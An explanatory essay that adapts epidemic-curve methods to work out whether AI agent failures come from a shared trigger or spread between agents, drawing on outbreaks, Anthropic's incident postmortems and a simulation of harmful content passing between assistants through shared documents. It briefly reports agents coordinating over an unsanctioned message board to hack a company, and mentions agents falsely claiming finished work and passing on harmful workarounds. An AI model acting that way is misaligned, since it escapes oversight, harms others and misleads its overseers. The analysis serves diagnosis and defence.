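# Point-source and propagated outbreak curves as evidence of how AI agent failures spread

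## Epidemic curves and their translation to AI agents

An epidemic curve is a histogram of the cases in an outbreak by time of onset. Epidemiologists use its shape to form a first idea of how the cases arose. A single tight cluster fits exposure to a shared source, such as a contaminated dish at a wedding, while successive waves fit person-to-person spread.

The same question arises for AI agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. When many running copies of an agent begin to misbehave within hours of each other, a single cause may have affected them all, or one copy may have set off the others. The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*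 (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the incident.

### Drawing the curve

Much of the standard teaching material on epidemic curves comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The horizontal axis of the curve shows time in equal intervals, and each case adds one box to the interval in which symptoms began, regardless of the date of diagnosis. In a CDC exercise, a patient who fell ill on 13 December and was diagnosed on 26 December is counted in the bar for the week of 7 December. As a rule of thumb, each bar should cover about a quarter of the average incubation period, the time from exposure to onset. For hepatitis A, which has an average incubation period of 28 to 30 days, that gives one-week bars.

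The width of the bars can change the apparent shape of the curve. CDC's *Lesson 6*, which teaches outbreak investigation, plots the same *Salmonella* outbreak several times. The outbreak followed a 2003 church fundraiser in Maryland, and investigators linked it to crab cakes. The curve has one peak with one-day bars but three with six-hour bars. The average incubation period for *Salmonella* is 12 to 36 hours, so the quarter rule allows bars of three to nine hours, which includes the six-hour bars. A reader could therefore follow the rule and still mistake the three peaks for three generations of spread, when the cases came from a shared meal.

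### The standard shapes

In a point-source outbreak, a group is exposed to the same source over a fairly short time, and the curve of cases climbs steeply and falls more slowly. Everyone who falls ill does so within one incubation period, meaning the full range of possible delays rather than the average. Hepatitis A takes between 15 and 50 days to appear, so cases from a single exposure can spread over 35 days. CDC gives the example of a 2001 outbreak at a Massachusetts sandwich shop, where the first onset fell in the week of 28 October and the last in the week of 18 November, which fits a point source. Counting back from the peak and from the first case puts the exposure in early or mid October, when an infected employee was working in the restaurant.

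If the source stays in place, the outbreak has a continuous common source and the peak flattens into a plateau. CDC's example is the 2008–2009 outbreak of *Salmonella* infection from contaminated peanut butter in the United States, in which cases rose gradually and then levelled off between mid-October and mid-December. A source that comes and goes produces an intermittent common-source outbreak, with irregular peaks separated by quiet stretches. In a hypothetical example from a CDC lesson, heavy rain contaminates a roadside spring, and only the people who fill their jugs after a storm fall ill. The curve has several waves even though no visitor has infected another.

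In a propagated outbreak, cases cause further cases. In the textbook version, the curve shows a series of peaks, each taller than the last and one incubation period after it. CDC's example is a measles outbreak in Aberdeen, South Dakota, in the winter of 1970–71, where the peaks came about 11 days apart. Such an outbreak usually fades after a few generations, because too few susceptible people remain or because countermeasures work.

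Some outbreaks are mixed, starting from a common source and continuing through transmission. In August 1988 shigellosis, a bacterial bowel infection, broke out among 3,000 women at a music festival. Many of them developed symptoms only after they got home, and over the following weeks several state health departments found new generations of cases that began with the festival-goers. *Gastro-enteritis outbreak among Nordic patients with psoriasis in a health centre* describes a similar outbreak on Gran Canaria. Investigators attributed the illnesses of 2 and 3 November to a common source and the later ones mainly to spread between people.

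### From shape to hypothesis

CDC's *Lesson 6* says that the curve "may provide clues" about the pattern of spread, and that investigators should turn such clues into hypotheses and test them. It also says that few propagated epidemics produce the classic series of rising peaks, since overlapping waves can hide one another. Testing a hypothesis requires data beyond the curve. After a company banquet in Virginia in 2003, investigators identified the beef as the source of illness because 65% of the people who had eaten it fell ill, compared with 11% of those who had not.

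The shape of an epidemic curve can leave the route of spread uncertain. *Emergence of New Norovirus Variants on Spring Cruise Ships* covers outbreaks on 13 ships, and the investigators had a curve of the initial outbreak for three of them. One curve indicated a point source, but the investigators could not find it. They believed that person-to-person spread was the main route across the ships.

A daycare centre in South Korea had 16 cases of norovirus over eight days in February 2023, with a peak of five on the sixth day. *An Epidemiologic Investigation for an Outbreak of Norovirus Infection* interprets the gradual rise as a sign of possible secondary transmission. Norovirus symptoms usually appear only 24 to 48 hours after exposure, so one brief exposure explains an eight-day outbreak poorly. A contaminated surface that kept infecting children would explain it better, without any child infecting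 another directly. The investigators mention continued environmental exposure, although all their environmental samples tested negative. The curve is evidence against a single brief exposure, but it does much less to distinguish continued environmental exposure from transmission between children.

Combining cases from different settings in one curve can also mislead. Epiville's *Data Analysis*, a teaching case from Columbia University, describes a fictional SARS outbreak with 66 cases in an apartment complex after a party on 1 August. A resident enters hospital on 3 August, and 22 of the 110 employees at risk there then fall ill. A student who plots all the cases together will overestimate the incubation period. Plotting the two groups separately shows a primary outbreak and a secondary one.

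### Intervals and the reproduction number

A small invented example separates the quantities that this reasoning depends on. Anna catches a virus on Monday. She infects Ben on Wednesday, before she feels anything, and her symptoms start on Friday. Ben's start on Saturday. Anna's incubation period is four days and Ben's is three. The generation interval, from Anna's infection to Ben's, is two days. The serial interval, from Anna's onset to Ben's, is one day. *Transmission of SARS-CoV-2 before and after symptom onset* uses the same definitions, and the three quantities fit together as follows:

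serial interval = generation interval + Ben's incubation period − Anna's incubation period

In the example, the serial interval is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1 day. If Ben instead falls ill on Thursday, after an incubation period of one day, the serial interval is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, and he shows symptoms a day before the person who infected him. Negative serial intervals do occur in real outbreaks. *Estimation of Serial Interval and Reproduction Number*, on the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in South Korea, had to shift its data by ten days before fitting most of its distributions because some serial intervals were negative. The order of symptom onset is therefore not a reliable record of who infected whom.

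The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further cases that one case causes. When R is above 1, the outbreak grows. R measures growth per generation, not per unit of time, and *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* describes the generation interval as the link between R and the speed of spread. If R is 2, the number of new cases doubles every week when the generation interval is one week, and six times an hour when it is ten minutes.

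R, the average number of cases each case causes, can mislead when it is calculated over a finished outbreak. If Anna infects Ben and Cara and the outbreak stops there, Anna has caused two cases, but the average over all three people is two thirds. Any finished outbreak that began with one case has an average below 1, however large it grew, because every case except the first has exactly one infector. Analysts therefore look at the early cases to see whether an outbreak was growing. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which simulates the spread of harmful content between agents with memories, calculates R separately for agents infected in the first 15 time steps and in the next 15. An average also hides how much agents differ in the number of others they infect. Among the agents infected by step 30, 43% infected no others, while the 20% that infected the most accounted for 62% of the spread.

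### Cases, onsets and exposures among agents

For agents, a case is one running copy that meets a fixed written definition of the failure. CDC builds case definitions from simple, objective criteria with limits of time, place and person, and most of these also apply to agents. A usable definition might cover any agent that was started between two stated dates in a named training run and whose log contains at least one attempt to write outside its assigned directory. An attempt and a successful write happen at different moments, so the definition has to state which one counts.

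CDC also warns against including the suspected exposure in the case definition. Investigators who suspect the west wing of a building should not define a case as an illness among people who worked in the west wing. The equivalent mistake with agents would be to count only those that misbehaved after reading a suspect message. Every case would then have been exposed to the message, so investigators could not tell whether agents that never saw it failed just as often.

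Analysts must fix the case definition before plotting the cases, because small changes in wording can change which cases count. A CDC exercise on eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, a muscle and blood disorder that appeared in 1989, applies an initial and a revised definition to the same seven patients and gets four cases each time, but not the same four. Agent logs make it more tempting to adjust the definition to fit an expected curve, since a search over millions of lines takes minutes and an analyst can keep changing the criterion until a gap closes or a second wave appears. If the definition has to change, the analyst should apply the new one to every agent and redraw the whole curve.

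Onset is the time of the first action that meets the definition. Under the definition above, an agent that only considers the forbidden write in its reasoning is not yet a case. The time of a monitor's alert corresponds to the date of diagnosis and does not belong on the axis.

Exposure is the moment when the suspected cause reaches an agent. If an operator changes the system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent receives) at noon, an agent that loads the new version at three o'clock is exposed at three. If one agent posts a message, another agent is exposed when the message enters its context, the text that the model works from. The incubation period runs from exposure to onset. For human diseases, CDC tells investigators to look up the average and minimum incubation periods in a manual. No such manual exists for a new kind of agent failure, so investigators must estimate the period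 from logs, sometimes the same logs whose curve they want to interpret. That weakens the point-source test, because they can't reliably tell whether cases fall within one incubation period without knowing how long it is.

The generation interval and the serial interval are the same for agents if an agent counts as a case from its onset. Both are then the time from one agent's first qualifying action to the first qualifying action of an agent it affects.

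### Shared triggers and channels of transmission

Typical shared triggers are a model update, a changed system prompt, a broken tool and a task that no agent can complete by permitted means. Failures typically spread between agents through direct messages, shared files, memory that agents keep between sessions, and package caches (local stores of software that many machines install from). *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which adapts epidemic models to agents, counts an event as contagion only if there is both a usable communication path and harmful adoption by the recipient. It also notes that shared prompts, common model versions and correlated loads can cause failures to cluster.

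Each standard outbreak pattern has a plausible counterpart in AI agent failures. A faulty prompt that an operator withdraws ten minutes after releasing it would be a point source for the agents that loaded it, and a broken tool that stays in service for a week would be a continuous source. A service that fails only under heavy load would be an intermittent source. An outbreak would be propagated if one agent left a harmful workaround in a shared file and the agents that adopted it passed it on. It would be mixed if several agents had first found the workaround independently while attempting the same impossible task.

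The analogy with disease is weaker because agents act when a schedule gives them a turn, so the spacing of cases may reflect the schedule. In the *Share-Borne AI Virus* simulations, the median generation interval was 10 time steps for every model, mainly because of how often agents got turns.

Copies of one model also share weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Human incubation periods vary partly because immune responses differ, as Epiville points out. Identical copies lack that source of variation, although their tasks and contexts differ. A trigger that works on one copy has a good chance of working on many, probably after similar delays.

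The last difference is how many others a single case can reach. A person with measles infects people nearby, but one message on a shared board can reach thousands of agents at once. The first case might then cause hundreds of others in a single generation, and the curve would show one steep peak. R for agents depends heavily on how they share messages, so *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* treats it as something to estimate for each deployment.

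These differences make two errors likely. An operator may mistake a shared trigger for transmission, for instance when agents load a faulty prompt in successive batches and fail in waves. The operator may then shut down the message channels but leave the prompt in place. An operator may also mistake transmission for a shared trigger, as when many agents read the same post and fail at nearly the same time, which looks like the effect of a model update. Rolling back the update would leave the post where other agents can still read it.

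## The curve left by one shared trigger

The onset time of a case is the time of exposure plus the incubation period. An agent that loads a faulty prompt at 09:00 and first misbehaves three hours later appears on the curve at 12:00. The curve left by a shared trigger therefore depends on when the trigger reached each agent and how long each agent then took to fail.

### Adding exposure and delay

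Suppose 100 agents load a faulty prompt at 09:00 and another 100 load it at 10:00. In each group, half the agents fail after one hour, 30% after two hours and the remaining 20% after three. The 09:00 group produces 50 new cases at 10:00, 30 at 11:00 and 20 at noon. The 10:00 group repeats the pattern an hour later, so the combined hourly counts are 50, 80, 50 and 20. The combined curve rises to a peak even though new failures within each group only decline.

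Mathematicians call this operation a convolution. For a curve with equal time intervals, it is:

cases at time t = sum over all earlier times s of (agents exposed at s × share of agents with a delay of t − s)

The formula assumes that agents exposed late have the same mix of delays as agents exposed early. If so, the variances add. Exposure times with a standard deviation of three hours and delays with a standard deviation of four hours give a curve with a standard deviation of five hours, because 9 + 16 = 25. An analyst who has only the curve can't recover the two original standard deviations, but does know that neither exceeds five hours.

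The curve is easiest to interpret when either the exposure times or the delays between exposure and failure vary very little. If the trigger reaches every agent at the same moment, the curve has the shape of the delay distribution. *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases* (Nishiura, 2007) makes this point about point-source outbreaks. If agents fail as soon as the trigger reaches them, the curve has the shape of the exposure pattern. Under continuous exposure, as Epiville notes, the curve gives no information about the average incubation period, because nobody knows when each case was exposed.

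### Sartwell's lognormal model

On 17 March 1914, 93 people caught typhoid from contaminated spaghetti at a church dinner in Hanford, California. *Evolutionary dynamics of incubation periods* (Ottino-Loffler, Scott and Strogatz, 2017) reports that their incubation periods ranged from 3 to 29 days, and that the most common was 6 days. The curve of cases from this one meal rose steeply and had a long tail.

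The epidemiologist Philip Sartwell found that incubation periods had the same lopsided distribution in twelve diseases. Coulter's summary of Sartwell's *The Distribution of Incubation Periods of Infectious Disease* (1950) reports medians from 2.3 hours for bacterial food poisoning to 105 days for serum hepatitis. In each disease, the logarithm of the incubation period roughly followed the bell-shaped normal distribution, so the period itself was roughly lognormal. In a lognormal distribution, delays shorter than half the median are as common as delays longer than twice the median.

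Sartwell measured the spread of incubation periods with a dispersion factor, the antilogarithm of the standard deviation of their logarithms. *Incubation periods of viral gastroenteritis* explains that about two-thirds of cases fall between the median divided by this factor and the median multiplied by it. In all but one of Sartwell's series, the factor lay between 1.14, for chickenpox, and 1.58, for typhoid. The width of a disease's curve is therefore roughly proportional to its median incubation period.

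Now suppose that a trigger reaches 1,000 agents at exactly 09:00, that all of them fail, and that their delays are lognormal with a median of two hours and a dispersion factor of 1.5. To cover about 95% of cases, the factor has to be raised to the power 1.96, which gives 2.21. The limits are then 120 ÷ 2.21 = 54 minutes and 120 × 2.21 = 266 minutes, so about 95% of onsets fall between 09:54 and 13:26. The expected hourly counts are:

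| Time of onset | New cases |
|---|---|
| 09:00–10:00 | 44 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 456 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 341 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 115 |
| 13:00–14:00 | 32 |
| after 14:00 | 12 |

Every agent was exposed at 09:00. An analyst who looks at the log at 11:00 sees a tenfold rise in failures from one hour to the next, which can be mistaken for rapid spread.

The usual biological explanation for the skew is that a pathogen multiplies exponentially until it reaches a threshold that sets off symptoms. If that takes 12 hours at the normal growth rate, a 50% faster rate shortens the delay by 4 hours, while a 50% slower rate lengthens it by 12. Ottino-Loffler and colleagues argue that chance alone can produce the skew. In their simulations, a pathogen takes over a network of cells one at a time. Under some conditions, more and more of its attempts land on cells it has already infected, so it can take a long time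 to infect the last few healthy ones. They also cite an experiment in which researchers injected hundreds of monkeys with identical doses of one strain of polio virus and still found roughly lognormal delays.

Language models usually choose their words by random sampling, so two copies of one AI model with the same task can take different paths and reach the same fault at different times, even though they share weights. The biological reason for expecting a lognormal curve does not apply to agents, because nothing multiplies inside them. Even for diseases, Nishiura considers the lognormal model an approximation based on experience and recommends comparing several distributions.

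### Working back to the exposure

Section 1's point-source test needed a known incubation period, which new agent failures lack. The lognormal model offers a partial way round this, because the lopsidedness of the curve contains information about when it began. Takeshi Hirayama, a Japanese epidemiologist who built on Sartwell's work, turned this into a simple formula. Let x be the unknown time from exposure to the median onset. Let a be the time from an early percentile to the median, and b the time from the median to the matching late percentile. On a logarithmic scale the two percentiles are equally far from the median, so:

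x ÷ (x − a) = (x + b) ÷ x, which gives x = ab ÷ (b − a)

Hirayama suggested using the 16th and 84th percentiles. In the example above, these fall at 10:20 and 12:00, with the median at 11:00, so a is 40 minutes and b is 60. The formula gives 2,400 ÷ 20 = 120 minutes before the median, which correctly puts the exposure at 09:00. An operator could then look for a change made at about that time.

An error of five minutes in one percentile can move the estimated exposure by an hour. If the 16th percentile were at 10:15 instead of 10:20, a would be 45 minutes and the formula would give 180 minutes, which puts the exposure at 08:00. Nishiura notes that the estimates depend heavily on the choice of percentiles, and that later statisticians replaced the formula with maximum likelihood, which uses every onset time. Both methods assume a single exposure without testing for it, so they will return a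 time of exposure for many curves that transmission produced.

Some researchers use Sartwell's model to judge what kind of outbreak they have. *Counting the dead to determine the source and transmission*, for example, fits it to daily deaths from a herpesvirus in oysters. But a poor fit is weak evidence against a common source. Nishiura describes a Japanese study of 86 outbreaks with a known date of infection. Only 61 passed a test for a lognormal distribution, so requiring a lognormal curve would have excluded the other 25.

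### Six weeks of cases from one release

In April and May 1979 an anthrax outbreak struck Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while US agencies suspected that spores had escaped from a military microbiology facility. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) traced the outbreak to a release from the facility during the day on Monday 2 April.

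Their evidence for the date came mostly from the locations of the cases and the weather. Of the 66 patients whose homes and workplaces they knew, 60 had probably lived or spent their days in a narrow zone running about 4 km south from the facility. Livestock died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, up to 50 km away. On 2 April the wind blew along that line for most of the day, which it seldom did during the rest of the month. Several patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes that began in the zone that morning. The investigators found no evidence of person-to-person transmission.

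The recorded onsets nevertheless ran from 4 April to 15 May, 2 to 43 days after the release. Meselson and colleagues put the most common incubation period at 9 to 10 days. In their case table, the weekly onsets of fatal cases number 28, 20, 6, 4, 2 and 2. A dozen of these onsets are estimated from the date of death.

Earlier estimates, based on very limited data, had put the incubation period of inhaled anthrax in humans at 2 to 6 days. An investigator who trusted them would have expected the last case from a release on 2 April to appear by 8 April, but more than two-thirds of the people who died fell ill later. The outbreak would have failed the point-source test, and the investigator might have looked for a source that was still active. Experiments on other primates suggested that the long tail occurred because spores can survive in the lungs for weeks.

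Hirayama's formula estimates the exposure date fairly well from these data. The tenth fatal onset was on 7 April, the median fell between 11 and 12 April, and the tenth from last was on 22 April. That gives a = 4.5 days, b = 10.5 days and x = 7.9 days, which puts the exposure late on 3 April, between one and two days after the release. The same dates imply a dispersion factor of about 2, well above the range that Sartwell found in most of his series. The dispersion factor for a new kind of agent failure could easily fall outside the familiar range too.

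The case definition affects these figures. *Quantitative Models of the Dose-Response and Time Course of Inhalational Anthrax* uses only 30 autopsy-confirmed cases, partly because an expert committee doubted the shortest reported incubation periods. The median then rises to 13 days, with a range of 5 to 40.

### What makes up an agent's delay

An agent's delay depends on how its work is organised. For example, one agent might load a faulty prompt, wait ten minutes for computing capacity, and then take twelve five-minute steps before it reaches the situation that the prompt handles badly. Its incubation period is 70 minutes. Another copy that waits only two minutes and reaches that situation after two such steps fails after 12 minutes.

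Some failures, such as an agent falsely claiming that it has finished, happen only at the end of a task. In a group that mixes 20-minute and eight-hour tasks, a single trigger for such a failure would produce an early cluster and a late one, which could look like two generations of spread. Starting the agents in batches would add more gaps to the curve.

An agent's exposure to a broken tool begins with its first call to that tool, so the steps before that call are part of the exposure pattern, not the incubation period. The curve depends only on the sum of the delay before the first call and the incubation period, so dividing them differently doesn't change it. But an operator who measures the incubation period from the tool's release will overestimate it by including the time before the first call.

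The distribution of delays can also peak at the first step and decline from there, a shape that no lognormal curve fits. If each agent has a 10% chance of calling the broken tool at each step, and every call causes a failure, 1,000 agents produce about 100 cases at the first step, 90 at the second and 81 at the third.

### Staged rollouts that look like growth

Operators often release an update to a few agents before the rest. Suppose that a faulty update reaches 1% of 1,000 agents on Monday, 10% by Tuesday and all of them by Wednesday, and that each agent fails on the day it receives the update. The three days then have 10, 90 and 900 new cases. No agent has affected another, but an analyst who assumed transmission with a generation interval of one day would calculate a reproduction number of 9 and then 10.

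If the median delay is two hours, as in the earlier example, and each stage starts in the morning, the cases also form a separate cluster each day. The curve then has three evenly spaced peaks, each taller than the last, like a textbook propagated outbreak. New cases stop on Thursday because every agent has already failed, just as a propagated outbreak would end when no susceptible agents were left.

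The growth disappears when the analyst divides each day's cases by the number of agents updated that day, which requires the rollout record. If only a fifth of updated agents fail, the counts of 2, 18 and 180 still look like rapid growth, but the failure rate among newly updated agents is 20% every day.

Staged releases are a sensible precaution because a few early failures give the operator a chance to stop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, normally releases this way. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes deploying to small "canary" groups first. Operators who release in stages should expect some of their shared-trigger failures to look as if they spread from one agent to another.

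### Overlapping faults at Anthropic in 2025

The same postmortem describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and September 2025. Anthropic measured the share of requests affected, not the number of failing agents. A request sent to the wrong server gets a worse answer almost immediately, so the pattern of cases follows the pattern of exposure. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, people were exposed on a single day and fell ill over the following weeks.

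On 5 August a routing error began to send some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic balanced traffic between servers increased the number of misrouted requests, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, a twentyfold rise that involved no transmission.

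Anyone who worked back from the spike would have arrived at the load-balancing change of 29 August. That change was a cause of the spike, but the routing error was more than three weeks older. Undoing the change would have removed most of the cases but left the routing error in place.

The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user sent to the wrong server once was likely to be sent there again, so bad answers followed one another within a conversation. Anthropic estimates that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its coding agent, during this period had at least one misrouted message. The rest had none, which helps explain why some users complained while others saw nothing wrong.

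Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. One corrupted the output, for instance by inserting Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The other came from a compiler, the software that translates code into machine instructions, and could make the system discard the most probable next word. Whether it appeared depended on seemingly unrelated details, such as whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools.

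User complaints came from all three faults, which differed in their symptoms, affected models and dates. Anthropic writes that the result looked like "random, inconsistent degradation". Its evaluations had missed the problem, and privacy controls limited engineers' access to the conversations in which it occurred. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect the rise to the load-balancing change. Complaints also come later than the failures they report.

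Separate curves for each platform and symptom would probably have helped, as they did in Epiville's SARS exercise. Misrouting peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own service but at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that also offers Claude. A large difference between platforms running the same model suggests a fault in the infrastructure rather than the model.

### A similar pattern in 2026

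Anthropic went through something similar the following spring. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a further round of complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
| Instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April |

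Each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule, so the total again looked like broad and inconsistent degradation.

The deletion bug had a built-in delay, because it affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. A fixed delay like this makes Hirayama's formula date the exposure too late. If a trigger reaches all agents at 09:00 and each agent's lognormal delay begins exactly an hour later, the formula puts the exposure at 10:00. An operator who searched the change log around 10:00 could miss the real cause or blame a harmless later change.

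The instruction to write shorter answers lowered the score on one of Anthropic's evaluations by 3%. A drop that small can show up in an average over many tasks, but there may be no single action that marks when an individual agent became a case. Without onset times, investigators can't draw an epidemic curve.

Analysts can use session logs to date more visible changes. The news site InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's independent audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files, which found a shift from researching code first towards editing it first. Based on that finding, an analyst could define a case as, for example, an agent's first edit to a file it has not read. Each session that met the definition would have an onset time, which the analyst could compare with the dates of the three changes.

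## The curve left by transmission between agents

When one agent's failure causes another's, each new case exposes more agents at a different time. An operator who searches the change log for a single time of exposure will therefore find at most the start of the outbreak.

### The renewal equation

Epidemiologists describe this process with the renewal equation:

i(t) = R × ∫ i(t − u) g(u) du

Here i(t) is the rate of new cases at time t, and g(u) is the distribution of generation intervals. The rate i(t) equals R times the sum of the earlier cases, each weighted by how common its present age u is as a generation interval. The equation has the same form as the convolution for a shared trigger, except that the exposures come from the outbreak's own earlier cases instead of a prompt or a tool.

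Suppose that 16 agents fail at 09:00 and that R is 2. A quarter of the generation intervals last one hour, half last two hours and a quarter last three. Each case therefore causes, on average, half a case after one hour, one case after two hours and half a case after three. There are 8 new cases at 10:00 and 20 at 11:00, of which 16 come from the original agents and 4 from the 10:00 cases. The next three hourly counts are 26, 37 and about 55. The curve dips at 10:00 and then climbs. If every interval lasted exactly two hours, the average interval would be the same, but the hourly counts from 09:00 would be 16, 0, 32, 0 and 64, with a gap between generations.

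*Unifying incidence and prevalence under a time-varying general branching process* traces the equation to work by Bellman and Harris on branching processes, in which each individual produces offspring at random ages. Their version has a constant R. If R changes during an outbreak, for instance when an operator closes a message channel, substituting the new value into the equation is not always valid, because the calculation also depends on how many further cases each earlier case produced.

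The equation also assumes that growth is deterministic and that the distribution of generation intervals stays the same over calendar time, according to *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics*. The first assumption is poor when there are only a few cases, because an agent that would affect two others on average may well affect none. The second fails as an outbreak grows. *Generation interval contraction and epidemic data analysis* (2007) shows that intervals shorten when many infectors compete for the same susceptible people. Similarly, an agent that would have picked up a harmful workaround from one agent's file at 15:00 may already have found it in another's at 13:00, and only the earlier contact counts. This can happen inside a single team that shares a folder, even while the failure is still rare across the deployment.

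For this reason, *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* distinguishes the intervals seen in an outbreak from the intrinsic ones, which depend only on how infectious a case is at each point after infection. The equation should use the intrinsic distribution. R must also be reduced as susceptible agents run out. If 60 of 100 agents have already failed and contacts are random, an R of 2 falls to 0.8.

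### Why the waves merge

An outbreak starts with one case at time zero, and its generation interval has mean m and standard deviation s. The first generation fails at time m on average, the second at 2m and generation k at k × m. If the delays between generations are independent, their variances add, so the failure times in generation k have a standard deviation of √k × s. The waves of failures are therefore centred m apart, but each is wider than the last.

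Two bell-shaped waves of equal size and width become a single hump once the distance between their centres is no more than twice their standard deviation. Neighbouring generations are m apart, so they merge roughly when:

m < 2 × √k × s, or k > (m ÷ 2s)²

If the mean interval is 60 minutes with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and the first case occurs at 09:00, the first wave is centred on 10:00 with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The fourth is centred on 13:00 with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. From the fourth wave on, neighbouring waves merge because their centres are only an hour apart.

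| s ÷ m | Standard deviation if the mean is 60 minutes | Waves merge at about generation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 minutes | 25 |
| 0.25 | 15 minutes | 4 |
| 0.5 | 30 minutes | 1 |

These limits are approximate, and mostly too high. The rule assumes that neighbouring waves are nearly normal in shape and similar in size. Sums of many intervals do become nearly normal, but the first wave has the shape of g, so the last row of the table is the least reliable. If each generation is twice as large as the one before, waves merge earlier, and the limits fall to about 14, 2 and less than 1. Random variation hides the waves even sooner. In a long series of equal waves at the limit, the peaks are only about 1.4% above the average level. In a bar of 100 cases, that is one or two cases, which can't be distinguished from the typical random variation of 10 either way. Waves are also blurred from the start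 if an outbreak begins with several cases spread over an hour.

Human diseases can easily fall in the lower half of the table. For COVID-19, *Epidemic modelling of monitoring public behavior using surveys during pandemic-induced lockdowns* assumes a mean generation interval of 5.06 days and a standard deviation of 2.11 days. The ratio is 0.42 and the limit is 1.4, so even an outbreak from a single case would lose its separate peaks after the first generation or two. This helps explain why few propagated epidemics show the textbook series of peaks, and it makes the absence of those peaks weak evidence against transmission.

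Once the waves have merged, the curve still has a growth rate, but that alone does not give R. When g follows a gamma distribution, a flexible, lopsided curve, and cases grow steadily at rate r, the formula in *Inferring the reproduction number using the renewal equation in heterogeneous epidemics* becomes:

R = (1 + r × s² ÷ m)^(m² ÷ s²)

If failures double every hour, the growth rate r is 0.69 per hour. With a mean interval of one hour and a standard deviation of half an hour, R is about 1.9. With a mean of two hours and a standard deviation of one hour, R is about 3.3. Preventing half of all transmissions would stop the outbreak in the first case but not in the second, so an operator who knows only the doubling time can't tell whether it would work.

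### What sets the interval

*The interval between successive cases of an infectious disease* (2003) lists the factors that determine the time between one case and the next, including the incubation period, the time from infection to infectiousness, the duration of infectiousness and any phase that the pathogen spends outside the human body. All of these have counterparts among agents. An agent that has adopted a harmful instruction may go an hour before it writes a file that others will read, and may then keep writing such files for days. The time that a file lies unread corresponds to the phase outside the body.

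The list also includes the proportion of infected people who become visibly ill. Some agents may pass on an instruction without doing anything that meets the case definition. If the middle agent in a chain of three does this, the log shows two cases separated by two generation intervals, and an analyst will mistake the two intervals for one long one.

### Simulated assistants that share documents

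*Share-Borne AI Virus* cites two 2024 studies, one by Lee and Tiwari and one by Yu and colleagues, in which harmful content spread directly from one language model to another. The paper's own simulations, from September 2026, are more useful for epidemic curves because the researchers reconstructed who infected whom and when.

Each person in the simulations has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants can't message one another and act only when their users ask them to read, write or edit a file, so one assistant can affect another only through a shared document. The researchers planted harmful content in a document and tracked which assistants took it up. The main tests covered 36 groups of 3 to 12 people over 10 to 20 time steps, with two runs per group for each of four models. The researchers then ran each model once in three groups of 30 people, with three planted documents and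 up to 60 time steps.

An assistant counted as infected as soon as it saved the harmful goal to memory or wrote it into a document, so the count includes carriers that never acted on the goal in a damaging way.

| Model | Infected, small groups | Infected, groups of 30 | R, steps 0–15 | R, steps 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 |
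| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 90–100% | 1.59 | 0.68 |

The high reach is partly a result of the experimental design. The researchers built the large groups so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially spread to every assistant, and the content had outside help surviving each hand-off. In tests on a different model without that help, the content fully infected 21% of assistants.

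Early R was above 1 for every model and 1.66 overall, but these estimates are based on 19 to 30 early infections per model. Spread was also very uneven. One Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would drop from 2.12 to about 1.4. No GPT-5.6 Luna assistant infected more than three others.

The number of infected assistants rose roughly in a straight line, by about one every two time steps, although an early R above 1 suggests an accelerating curve. An epidemic curve of these onsets would be nearly flat, which is the textbook sign of a continuous common source. The researchers attribute the steady pace to the limited rate at which people exchanged documents and to the shrinking pool of uninfected assistants.

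Nor would the curve show separate generations. The median generation interval was 10 time steps, and the middle half of the intervals lay between 7 and 16. If the intervals are lognormal, the standard deviation of their logarithms is:

ln(16 ÷ 7) ÷ 1.349 = 0.61

The figure 1.349 is the distance between the quartiles of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is √(e^(0.61²) − 1), or about 0.67. The lognormal assumption fits the reported figures fairly well, since it implies a median of √(7 × 16) = 10.6. At a ratio of 0.67, the merging limit is about 0.6, so even the first two generations merge. The limit is rough because the waves would be lopsided rather than normal, but the overlap is large. The first generation would centre on step 12 and the second on step 24, with standard deviations of about 8 and 11 steps.

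The true spread could be wider, because runs ended after 51 to 55 steps, which cut off the longest intervals. The researchers also inferred each infector from the order of events, using the last document with a possible source that an assistant read before it became infected. This probably introduced few errors, because 90% of the assistants not given a planted document had read no other document judged infected before the one that infected them.

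The interval mainly reflects the turn schedule, and the researchers warn against comparing it with biological values. Among infected assistants, the correlation between the time of the first turn and the time of infection was 0.96. If every agent in a deployment checked for messages at fixed times, the intervals could be much more regular, and the waves therefore visible.

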